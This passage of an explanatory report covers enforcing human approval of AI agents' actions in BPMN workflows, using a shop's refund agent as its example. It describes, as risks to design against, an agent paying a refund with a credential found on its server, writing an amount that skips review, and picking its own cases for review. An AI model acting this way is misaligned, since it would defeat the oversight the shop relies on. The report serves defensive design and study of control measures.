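Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, explain how the power to approve a change can become separate from the power to make it. In an ordinary software team, the person who approves a code change typically also has the login that puts it into effect. An agent's own process, however, may have the login while a person reads the change on another screen, so the change can go ahead without her approval.

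They give the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor as examples. Both restrict which files and network addresses an agent can reach, but the commands it runs can typically access the user's credentials. Similarly, if the refund agent can run commands on a server that stores the payment password, it could pay a refund itself, even though the BPMN diagram shows "Pay refund" outside the agent's box.

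Bindschaedler and colleagues would give the credential only to a small program, called an adapter, that checks for a valid approval before it acts. They suggest several ways to do this, which a shop could combine:

- The system creates a short-lived credential for one particular payment, and only the adapter receives it.
- The network blocks the agent from the payment provider's address, and a relay forwards only calls with a valid approval record.
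- A sandbox hides the credential from the agent's tools and leaves them a single command, which requests the payment.

A BPMN diagram shows none of this, but a domain expert can ask the developers who has the payment password and have them try to pay €500 from inside the agent's environment.

### Removing the approval from the graph

If the engine is the only way to pay, the remaining danger is a path through the diagram that skips the approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such paths. It treats a workflow as a graph, deletes every human step and follows the remaining arrows from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, it prints the route. Its structural checks take about a tenth of a second even for a graph with 5,000 steps.

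In the refund process, the search finds a route at once:

```
(Request received) -> ... -> {Over €200?} -> no
                   -> {merge} -> {+ split} -> [Pay refund]
```

This is a false alarm, because the shop wants small refunds to take this route. The check ignores the conditions at gateways, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how many false alarms result. Setting the amount to €500 fixes this one by closing the "no" arrow. With both review tasks deleted, every route then ends at "Over €200?", so the search can't reach the payment.

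That result doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the case before payment. Suppose the modeller draws the arrow from the 24-hour timer straight to the merge before the payment. The timer is attached to the border of the clerk's task, so deleting the task also deletes the timer and its arrow, and the faulty model passes. Every route to the payment goes through the clerk's task, but on one of them the token waits there for 24 hours and then continues to the payment without anyone having looked at the case.

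A better test keeps the tasks and deletes only the approvals. The clerk and the supervisor may reject a refund or fail to answer, but they never approve one. For €500, the test gives these results:

| Model | Reviewer rejects | Clerk doesn't answer | Can the shop pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | Refusal letter | Case goes to the supervisor, who rejects it or leaves it waiting | No |
| Timer leads to the merge | Refusal letter | Payment | Yes |

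The test should also include a case where a clerk submits the form without choosing an answer. If "yes" is the default arrow at "Approved?", the workflow releases the money anyway.

Xavier and colleagues apply their check to agent frameworks rather than BPMN, where human steps are easier to find. For LangGraph, their program looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it would mistake a human step named "Review refund" for a language model step. In a BPMN file, the type "user task" shows that a person does the review, unless the deployer has assigned that task to an agent.

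Ten of the 18 workflows tested in the paper had no human step. The workflows were written for the paper and included known faults, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is. It is also easy to write a faulty rule. One of the paper's sample policies, "Deploy approval", requires an approval at some point after new software goes into use. A similar rule for refunds would be satisfied if a clerk approved a payment the shop had already made.

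### When the agent supplies the amount

The test above assumes the €500 is correct, but in the refund process the agent writes the amount and the gateway uses it without checking it. Suppose "Pay refund" has the payment provider refund the whole order. If the agent misreads the email and records €150, the gateway works as designed and sends the token along the "no" arrow, and the shop pays €500 without a review.

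de Leoni, Felli and Montali (2018), in *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models*, record which variables each step reads and writes. Their example is a credit request whose amount determines how thoroughly the bank assesses it. The same record for the faulty refund process reveals the problem:

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Propose refund (agent) | Email, order | Proposed amount |
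| "Over €200?" | Proposed amount | Nothing |
| Pay refund | Order total | Payment |

The gateway tests one number and the shop pays another.

A checking program could miss this if it treats the agent like ordinary software. *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (Della Penna and Melatti, 2025) distinguishes input variables, which come from people or the start of the process, from process variables, which the process sets itself. The agent's amount is a process variable under this definition, because a service task writes it. But an approval check should treat it as an input that can have any value, since no rule fixes what the agent will write. The search then finds the "no" route again for an order worth €500, and this time the alarm is justified.

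The first remedy is to make the payment use the amount that the gateway tested. An ordinary program should calculate that amount from the order database, so the agent supplies only the item and the reason. The gateway should also test the new refund plus any earlier refunds on the order. Otherwise a customer who sends four requests for €125 would start four separate cases, none of which reaches the limit.

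The payment program should then check everything again just before it pays. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the approval record contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of exactly what the clerk approved. The adapter rejects anything else and accepts each approval only once. If the clerk lowers €500 to €450, the record contains hashes of the original, her change and the result, and the adapter can pay only the result.

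*ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar control that checks a tool call's exact arguments, the stage of the work, the required evidence and the remaining budget. If no permission covers a call, the agent can request one, but the reviewer may be another language model. The shop would have to make a clerk the reviewer for payments over €200.

### What formal verification can establish

Researchers were proving properties of process models long before anyone put a language model in one. The best-known property is soundness. Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues (2024), in *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models*, use a definition with three conditions:

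- **Option to complete:** every case that starts eventually finishes.
- **Proper completion:** when a case finishes, each of its tokens is in a different end event.
- **No dead activities:** every activity can happen in at least one case.

They also check for safeness, meaning that no arrow ever has two tokens at once. The €150 refund that waits forever at a plus sign violates the option to complete. The dashed timer that lets both the clerk and the supervisor approve a refund violates safeness, because two tokens can reach the arrow after the merge.

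Their tool explores every state the model can reach and, if it finds an error, replays the tokens' movements up to that point. It took 1 to 10 milliseconds on each of eight realistic models and found faults in two of them. The tool also suggests repairs, such as replacing one kind of gateway with another, but it can't determine whether a repair changes who has to approve what.

A sound process can still allow a €500 payment without approval. For example, if the timer leads straight to the merge, every case finishes and no token is left over. *A higher-order transformation approach to the formalization and analysis of BPMN* (2023) separates general properties like soundness from custom properties of one model, and the approval rule is a custom property. The fast tool by Kräuter and colleagues doesn't check custom properties, data or time. None of the four BPMN formalisations they compare covers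 ad-hoc sub-processes. For the approval check, a developer could replace the agent's box with a single step, provided nothing inside the box can make a payment.

Data makes verification harder. De Leoni and colleagues point out that no method can decide soundness for every process with data, because steps that do arithmetic can simulate any computer program. Their own method works when conditions only compare variables with fixed values. The infinitely many possible refund amounts then reduce to a few ranges, such as "up to €200" and "over €200", and a program can search them all. A running total needs addition, so an outside program would have to calculate it and pass it to the process as a single number.

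The modeller can state the approval rule as a situation that must never occur. *On the Marriage of Theory and Practice in Data-Aware Business Processes* (2025) takes this approach with an extended form of BPMN and a model checker, a program that searches for a way to reach the forbidden state. For the refund process, that state could be:

```
paid = true  and  amount > 200  and  approved ≠ true
```

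If the search is complete and finds no violation, the rule holds for every path in the model. Testing gives weaker assurance but may be easier. Della Penna and Melatti translate a BPMN process and its decision tables into a Java program, run it on semi-random inputs, and report which steps and arrows the tests reached. If no test reached the refusal letter, the shop would know it needs more tests. Della Penna and Melatti note that common modelling tools such as Camunda's detect only syntax errors.

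A proof also depends on its assumptions about the agent. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies agent workflows on the assumption that each language-model step meets its specification. This helps to show that the steps fit together, but it's the wrong assumption for an approval. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an organisation can't fully control its agents. A proof that the shop never pays €500 without approval should likewise hold even if the agent writes nonsense.

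### A language in which agents can't skip a check

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti prove a guarantee of this kind for the software-development language in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*. A process in this language has modes, validators and approval rules.

A mode is a stage of work with its own tools, and no tool belongs to two modes. In the standard arrangement, agents can edit code only in the producer mode and merge it into the main version only in the reviewer mode. Only a person can move work from one mode to the next.

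Validators check the work and return "pass", "warn" or "blocker". The approval rule sets whether one, a majority or all of them must pass it. If enough do, the engine issues a signed permit for that one task, and no task can run without a permit. If warnings leave too few passes, the work goes back for repair, up to a fixed number of times. A blocker, or a problem that remains after the last repair, stops everything until a person decides.

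The guarantee is that no task runs until a validation has produced its permit. Prifti and colleagues prove this by showing that none of the engine's rules lets a task run without a permit or issues a permit despite a blocker. They also checked the core of the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The proof assumes that agents can't forge permits, can't reach tools outside their mode, and can't act except through the engine. If the refund agent had the payment password, the last two assumptions would fail.

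The agent can't skip validation, but validation doesn't necessarily include human approval. If the validators passed a €500 refund, the shop could pay it without a clerk, unless payment was in a separate mode that a person had to start. Enforcing the rules also doesn't make them sensible. Bindschaedler and colleagues took a rule that waived human review for short, apparently low-risk passages and applied it to past translations of Wikipedia articles. The rule's decision differed from the human's in about 63% of the additional cases it exempted.

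Prifti and colleagues also estimate how much enforced checks could help. Their example has five stages, an agent that makes a mistake in 10% of them, and three validators that each miss 20% of mistakes, including some of the same ones. Without enforced checks, about 41% of runs would contain an unnoticed mistake (1 − 0.9⁵). With them, at most about 3% would, and roughly another 5% would stop and wait for a person. The comparison favours enforcement because it assumes that an agent working from written instructions never catches its own mistakes.

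#### The same method as text and as a process

They tested part of the system on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with hidden tests that show whether a repair works. Agents received the bug report alone, the report with written instructions to make the smallest change that fixes the reported fault, or the report with those instructions and a process that enforced them. In that process, a validator sent back any repair that was too broad, allowing up to four attempts.

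| Model and sample | Bugs | Report alone | Written instructions | Executed process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, first sample | 94 | 59.6% | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, second sample | 96 | 49.0% | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, first sample | 98 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, third sample | 191 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 67.0% |

The percentages are the share of bugs the agents fixed. Written instructions made no significant difference in any of these runs. Prifti and colleagues report a gain of 14 to 22 points from the executed process, but their table shows gains of 14 to 20 points over the written instructions and 10 to 22 over the bug report alone. The smallest gain, 10 points, could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

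The gain came from feedback and further attempts rather than from the permits. Agents fixed 59.7% of the bugs in the third sample when the same loop ran as an ordinary program without the engine, compared with 60.7% with the engine and 49.2% with written instructions. These figures come from a separate round of scoring, so they differ slightly from the table. With a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, the process didn't help significantly because the agent couldn't use the criticism.

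This is good evidence that software should carry out a check where it can, instead of just describing the check to the agent. It provides little evidence about approvals, because all the tasks were bug fixes, the language wasn't BPMN, and fixing a bug isn't the same as obeying a limit. More importantly, the engine ran in an advisory setting, so it sent work back but never stopped it. Prifti and colleagues explain that a benchmark without people counts a task that waits for a human decision as a failure, so a real approval step could only lower the score. The case for a binding approval therefore depends on the proof and on whether its assumptions hold in a particular organization.

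### Comparing the log with the model

If the BPMN model is only documentation or text given to the agent, a team can still check afterwards whether the agent followed it. Conformance checking does this by comparing an event log with the process model. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), it identifies where each recorded case breaks the model's rules and calculates fitness, a score for how well a case or the whole log conforms.

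The techniques fall into three main groups. Rule-based techniques test each case against rules such as "no payment over €200 before approval". Token replay moves tokens through the model in the order the log records, and counts the tokens missing when a step needed them and those left over at the end. Alignment finds the permitted sequence closest to the recorded one and lists the differences.

Suppose the log contains this case:

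```
Read request, Check order, Propose refund (500), Pay refund
```

If the technique looks only at the order of steps, the case is perfect, because small refunds take the same path. It has to read the amount as well. For a large refund, and leaving out the gateways and the notification, the model is a line of five steps with "Review refund" before "Pay refund". In a replay, one token stays in front of the review and the payment lacks one. The replay consumes five tokens and produces five, so the usual formula gives:

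```
fitness = ½ (1 − missing/consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining/produced)
        = ½ (1 − 1/5) + ½ (1 − 1/5)
        = 0.8
```

A refund that nobody approved has a fitness score of 0.8. If seven out of 1,000 large refunds were unapproved and the rest scored 1, the average would still be 0.9986. A manager should therefore ask for the number of unapproved refunds rather than the fitness score.

The log must also include every payment. If the agent pays with a password it found on the server, the process engine does not record the payment, so the shop should compare the engine's log with the payment provider's.

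A log of the steps inside the agent's box can also show when the agent reached a correct answer without looking anything up. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to tool-using agents partly for this reason.

#### Agent Behavior Mining

Most agent frameworks keep detailed logs for developers, but process-mining tools can't readily analyse them. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for such logs. The team works at SAP, which sells process-mining software. The format has events for a user's message, the start and finish of an agent's work, and each language-model call, tool use and transfer to another agent. It also records times, costs, errors and, where available, the model's reasoning. It follows XES, an existing standard for event logs, so ordinary process-mining tools can read it.

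The test used a simulated coffee shop in which four agents running on GPT-4.1 took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. Eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants, enterprise architects and managers, used the system for an hour and produced 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures.

Conformance checking showed that the order agent sometimes skipped calculating the total. The barista agent sometimes skipped estimating the preparation time and then remade an item, which the process model didn't allow at that point. Similar orders also took different paths. Among the 371 cases, the barista agent estimated the time before making the drink in one group of 13 but not in another group of four.

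The 18 practitioners then explored the results on dashboards. The view of different paths was chosen as one of the most valuable by 78% of them, ahead of agent performance (50%) and compliance (44%). Most (83%) reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. Vu and colleagues measured only the practitioners' opinions, not whether they made better decisions or found more violations. Since some failures were deliberate, the log can't show how often agents skip steps in real use.

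The format has no separate event for a human approval. To check the €200 rule, the shop would have to combine the agent's log with the engine's record of who completed "Review refund". Vu and colleagues list analysis across human tasks and agent decisions as future work. They also warn that some models provide no record of their reasoning, so an analyst using their logs can see that an agent skipped a step but not why.

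### A wrong refund that follows the process

Suppose a customer claims that her €150 toaster arrived broken and sends a photo of somebody else's toaster. The agent looks up the order, checks her refund history, examines the photo and proposes a full refund. The refund is a mistake, even though the process is sound, the amount is correct and below the limit, and the log matches the model.

A process model doesn't control how well the agent reasons inside a step. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that BPMN can't guarantee a correct result or a suitable choice of tool. A BPMN process can require the agent to look at a photo before it proposes a refund, restrict its tools, and reject a proposal that gives no reason or refunds more than the price of the toaster, but it can't determine whether the photo supports the claim.

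To find out how often this goes wrong, the shop could have the engine pick small refunds at random, for example one in 20, and send them to a clerk before payment. The engine has to choose them, because an agent that picked its own cases for review would tend to leave out the ones it was wrongly sure about. If 5% of small refunds were mistaken and the clerk recognised every mistake, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

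## Does an approval step amount to human oversight?

A BPMN engine can send a clerk a random sample of small refunds and hold every large one until she answers. In both cases, the user task guarantees that she answers, but not that she thinks about the refund first. If she clicks "approve" after four seconds without opening the customer's photo, the token moves on as it would after ten minutes of checking.

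### What the clerk needs

To review a refund properly, the clerk needs information about the case, enough time, the authority to decide and a real option to refuse. BPMN can specify part of each of these.

| Need | Visible in the diagram | In attributes or forms | Outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Data objects connected to her task, notes | The fields on her screen | Whether the evidence is true, and whether she reads it |
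| Time | That a deadline exists, and what follows it | The length of the deadline | Her other work, the number of cases waiting |
| Authority | Her lane or role | Who may claim the task | Her training, her manager's support |
| Option to refuse | An arrow for rejection | Extra fields to fill in when she refuses | What a refusal costs her |

A modeller can connect the customer's email and the order history to "Review refund" as data objects, drawn as small sheets of paper. A reader of the diagram then knows that the clerk is supposed to get both.

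The timer limits how long a refund may wait, but BPMN has no symbol for how many minutes the clerk should have for reviewing it. The engine's log records when she claims and completes each task, so the shop can at least find approvals that took her only four seconds.

An arrow labelled "no" in a BPMN diagram doesn't make refusal a real option. If the approver's manager counts closed cases and every rejection leads to a phone call with an angry customer, the approver has good reasons to approve. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, lists several common but wrong assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system.

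One advantage of BPMN is that a process can assign the review to someone other than the agent's user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user typically has to pursue her own goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing harm. In the refund process, the reviewer is a clerk who isn't trying to get anything else out of the agent.

### What process-management practitioners expect

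Many organisations will design approval steps before they have any experience with agents. Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, most from selected multinational companies, for *Agentic Business Process Management: Practitioner Perspectives on Agent Governance in Business Processes*. Only ten of the 22 knew the term "agentic AI", and none had practical experience with it. Their answers are therefore expectations, often based on older software robots that repeat fixed steps.

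They hoped that agents would save time, improve data quality, monitor compliance and let a company handle more work without hiring proportionally more staff. They feared bias, opaque decisions, cyberattacks, job losses and unauthorised decisions, and worried that people would rely on agents so much that their own judgement would suffer.

Most of the participants' ideas about control fit the refund process well. They would let agents do low-risk work alone, keep people in charge of critical decisions, and give an agent more freedom as trust grows. For complex decisions, one participant wanted the agent to explain how it reached its proposal, which data it used and the possible consequences. Participants saw responsibility for failures as shared, but thought the organisation deploying the agent was ultimately responsible.

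Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues turn the interviews into six recommendations:

1. **Business context:** define the agent's goals, expected benefits and costs.
2. **Guardrails:** keep the agent within legal, ethical and organisational rules.
3. **Human-agent collaboration:** assign roles, and identify when a person must step in.
4. **Customisation:** decide how much autonomy the agent has, how people review its work, and how much it documents and explains.
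5. **Risk management:** monitor performance and prevent unwanted changes in the agent's behaviour.
6. **Adoption:** fit the agent into existing systems and keep a fallback.

A BPMN model is a good place to record the third recommendation and parts of the fourth. But the recommendations are general. From them, the shop would know to decide how clerks review refunds, but not how to stop the reviews from becoming a formality, which was one of the practitioners' fears.

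### How carefully people check an AI system's work

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent test of approvals for agents. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

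Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with that check, and it didn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents. A refund proposal is more like a plan than a computer command, because the clerk can judge it from her own experience. The shop should therefore ask her to review a few complete decisions rather than approve every tool call.

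Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports on agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions went ahead without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

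#### Better information, more time

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the reviewer's screen matters. They asked 80 volunteers, recruited through social media, to each approve or deny 12 actions by an office agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem. The same problem arises when a refund agent proposes a harmless-looking €125 refund for the fourth time on one order.

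Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

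The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence that giving people the facts at all helped is more convincing, but they took about twice as long to decide. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions.

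The shop also shouldn't judge a screen by how confident the clerks feel. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence among 36 people working with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants missed the defect in 43 of these tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that difference may be time spent fixing the code.

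Feedback may help people find defects. Participants found 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though practice could also explain the improvement. An obvious failure made them more careful only briefly. They found half of the hidden defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

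#### Experts and the cost of refusing

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

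In a European Commission experiment on hiring and lending, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Interviews afterwards suggested a need for guidance on when to override the AI. The clerk may also need such guidance, since "review the refund" doesn't specify what would justify a refusal.

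The effort it takes to reject an output also affects oversight. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This half rejected fewer figures than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. If the clerk has to write a reason only when she refuses, approving becomes the easier choice. The form could ask for a short reason whether she approves or refuses.

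People in that experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. A clerk may likewise notice €550 instead of €500 but miss that the policy doesn't cover dented lids. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference.

None of these experiments tested trained clerks using a process engine, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance varies with the task, the screen and how accountable people are. So the exact rates may not apply to refunds. Still, the shop would be unwise to assume that clerks catch most errors before measuring how many they catch.

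### Ten hours of review a day

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day, 10% of them exceed €200, and a careful review takes six minutes:

1,000 × 0.10 × 6 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

Two clerks can do this if each has five hours a day for reviews. If the shop lowers the limit to €100 and this doubles the number of cases, the reviews take 20 hours a day. Without more staff, the clerks either spend three minutes on each case or fall behind by 100 cases a day. If they fall behind, the 24-hour timer sends those 100 cases a day to the supervisor through a path meant for exceptions, even though the diagram looks the same as before.

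Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, offers a simple model of what happens when reviewers keep going past their limit. A reviewer catches every error until she reaches her capacity, C. Each further review lowers her chance of catching an error by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

```
r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

Here n is the number of cases she has reviewed. The next table applies the formula to two clerks who can each carefully review 50 cases a day. It assumes that the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong regardless of amount, that cases arrive in random order, and that a wrong refund loses its full value. The refund amounts are invented and average €750 above €500, €250 between €200 and €500, €140 between €100 and €200, €70 between €50 and €100, and €25 below €50.

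| Review refunds over | Cases a day | Hours at six minutes each | Wrong refunds caught, of 50 | Caught among the five over €200 | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | €1,130 |
| €200 | 100 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | €2,000 |
| €100 | 200 | 20 | 7.6 | 3.8 | €2,040 |
| €50 | 400 | 40 | 9.6 | 2.4 | €1,630 |
| €0 | 1,000 | 100 | 15.6 | 1.6 | €1,290 |

With a lower limit, the clerks catch more wrong refunds overall but fewer large ones, because many of the large ones reach them when they are tired. Lowering the limit from €200 to €100 prevents little additional loss, and lowering it further increases losses.

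The formula is an assumption about fatigue, not a measurement. Turan used it to simulate reviews of 125 actions by coding agents. With a reviewer capacity of 50, 22% of the dangerous actions got through when 72% of all actions were sent for review, and 39% got through when every action was sent. Anthropic's test suggests that reviewers do get worse over a session, but that even fresh ones are far from perfect. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found about 40% of hidden defects. If the clerks caught 40% of errors at their best, the €200 limit would stop two of the day's 50 wrong refunds.

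### Reviewing before, after or during the work

Even perfect clerks would miss 45 of those 50 refunds, because those 45 are below the limit. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, following the work as it happens or reviewing the result afterwards, depending on risk, trust and time pressure.

The refund process already requires approval before payment. This pattern suits actions that are expensive and hard to undo, because the money stays in the shop until somebody agrees, but customers have to wait and each case adds to the clerks' hours. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends distinguishing between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach. In BPMN, the "no" arrow from "Approved?" denies only the one refund, and ruling out the approach requires changing the agent's instructions or the process.

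Sampling afterwards suits small refunds:

```
[Pay refund] -> [Draw random number] -> {In sample?}

{In sample?}  no  -> (Refund complete)
              yes -> [Clerk: Check paid refund] -> {Correct?}

{Correct?}    yes -> (Refund complete)
              no  -> [Clerk: Correct refund] -> (Refund corrected)
```

If the engine picks one in 20 of the 900 small refunds, a clerk has 45 to check each day, which takes four and a half hours on top of the ten. No customer has to wait. She would find about two wrong refunds a day, though the shop may not get that money back. The main benefit is knowing how often the agent is wrong. After 20 working days, her 900 checks would measure an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, if she recognises every error.

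In the third pattern, a supervisor watches the overall figures and can stop the agent. Dumas and colleagues give people a similar role in autonomous processes, where they step in only to prevent undesired consequences. It needs two connected processes:

```
Supervisor's process, every hour:
    [Supervisor: Check refund figures] -> {Stop?}
    {Stop?}  no  -> (Figures normal)
             yes -> (Send signal "stop refunds")

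Refund process:
    [Assess, review and pay] -> (Refund complete)
        on signal "stop refunds" -> [Clerk: Take over case]
```

A BPMN signal is a broadcast that any running case can catch. Here, a boundary event with a solid outline catches it, so the engine cancels the work in the box and a clerk takes over. The supervisor might notice that refunds have doubled since morning, or that one order has had four payments of €125. She is unlikely to notice a single wrong refund, and an hour's payments can go out between two checks.

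The signal also reaches only cases already running. A request that arrives later starts as usual, unless the modeller adds a gateway at the start of the process to check whether refunds are on hold. The engine can't call back a payment it has already sent, so the clerk has to check whether one has gone out before she continues the case.

Requiring approval for large refunds, checking a small sample of the rest and having a way to stop everything would probably work better for this shop than lowering the approval limit. An automated check, added as a service task before "Over €200?", could also help. It should be able to send more cases to the clerk but not to exempt large refunds from approval. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

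### What the EU AI Act requires

The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The refund agent is probably not one of them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. An agent in a bank's loan process is therefore much more likely to fall under the rules.

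In its current text, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

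Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every result, so sampling or monitoring may be enough for some systems. It is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. A modeller can draw two user tasks for this, but BPMN has no symbol to require that different people complete them.

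These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product rules in Annex I. The duties for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In general, a system already in use before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

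A process model could document part of what the two articles require:

| Requirement | What a BPMN model can document | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | A monitoring task and how often it happens | Training, test results |
| Stay aware of over-reliance | At most a note | Training, the share of errors that reviewers catch |
| Interpret the output correctly | The data that the reviewer receives | Whether reviewers understand the screen |
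| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A rejection path, steps for undoing work | Whether people use them |
| Stop the system safely | A stop signal and what follows it | A trial stop |
| Have competence, training, authority and support | The role responsible | Staff records, workload, managers' conduct |

The hardest part to document is that people can oversee the system "effectively". IAPP reports that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A BPMN lane labelled "clerk" adds little to that. The engine's log is better evidence because it records who decided each case, how long they took and how often they refused.

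A deployer could also repeat Anthropic's test on its own staff. The refund shop could occasionally plant wrong proposals, block the payments and count how many the clerks catch. If the clerks approve 15 out of 20 planted proposals, the shop should change the form, the workload or the limit before it relies on their review.

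## Does a BPMN model mean the same in every tool?

Camunda's *BPMN* describes a diagram as both a picture that anyone involved can read and an XML specification for an engine. The picture is much more portable between products than the specification. This matters to the refund shop, which may spend months getting the clerk's form, her workload and the €200 limit right. If it then moves to another process engine, her review has to work there too.

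### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

BPMN defines the symbols, the XML format, the rules by which tokens move, and what a product must support to claim conformance. *An Ontological Analysis of Business Process Modeling and Execution* (2019) lists separate conformance types for modelling processes, running them, running them through an older language called BPEL, and modelling choreographies, which show the messages between participants. A drawing tool can therefore conform without being able to run processes.

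A modelling tool can also conform to one of three smaller classes. The Descriptive class covers the basic symbols, and the Analytic class adds others, such as the boundary timer. The Common Executable class is for tools that produce models an engine can run, and it requires certain technical languages, such as XPath for reading data.

*On the Evolution of BPMN 2.0 Support and Implementation*, by Geiger, Harrer and colleagues, quotes the standard's requirement that engines "MUST fully support and interpret" its execution rules. But no authority certifies engines, so any vendor can claim to conform.

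The standard also leaves open much of what makes "Review refund" an approval step, such as the contents of the clerk's form and the staff directory where the engine looks her up. It doesn't require a particular scripting language, and modellers can write conditions in languages other than XPath. It has no fields for a prompt or a language model.

The condition behind "Over €200?" shows the effect. Sunaric, Verbruggen and Bork (2025), in *Vanilla-Converter*, translate conditions from Camunda 7 into FEEL, the expression language of DMN, for Camunda 8. An engine called SpiffWorkflow uses Python. The same test could look like this:

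```
XPath (the original file)    getDataObject('refund')/amount > 200
Camunda 7                    ${amount > 200}
Camunda 8 (FEEL)             = amount > 200
SpiffWorkflow (Python)       amount > 200
```

All four give the same result as long as the amount is a number. If the agent leaves it empty, Python stops with an error, whereas FEEL returns "null", which the engine must treat as either an error or "not true". If the engine treats it as "not true", the token would follow the default arrow and the shop would pay without a review. After any move, the shop should test a refund with no amount.

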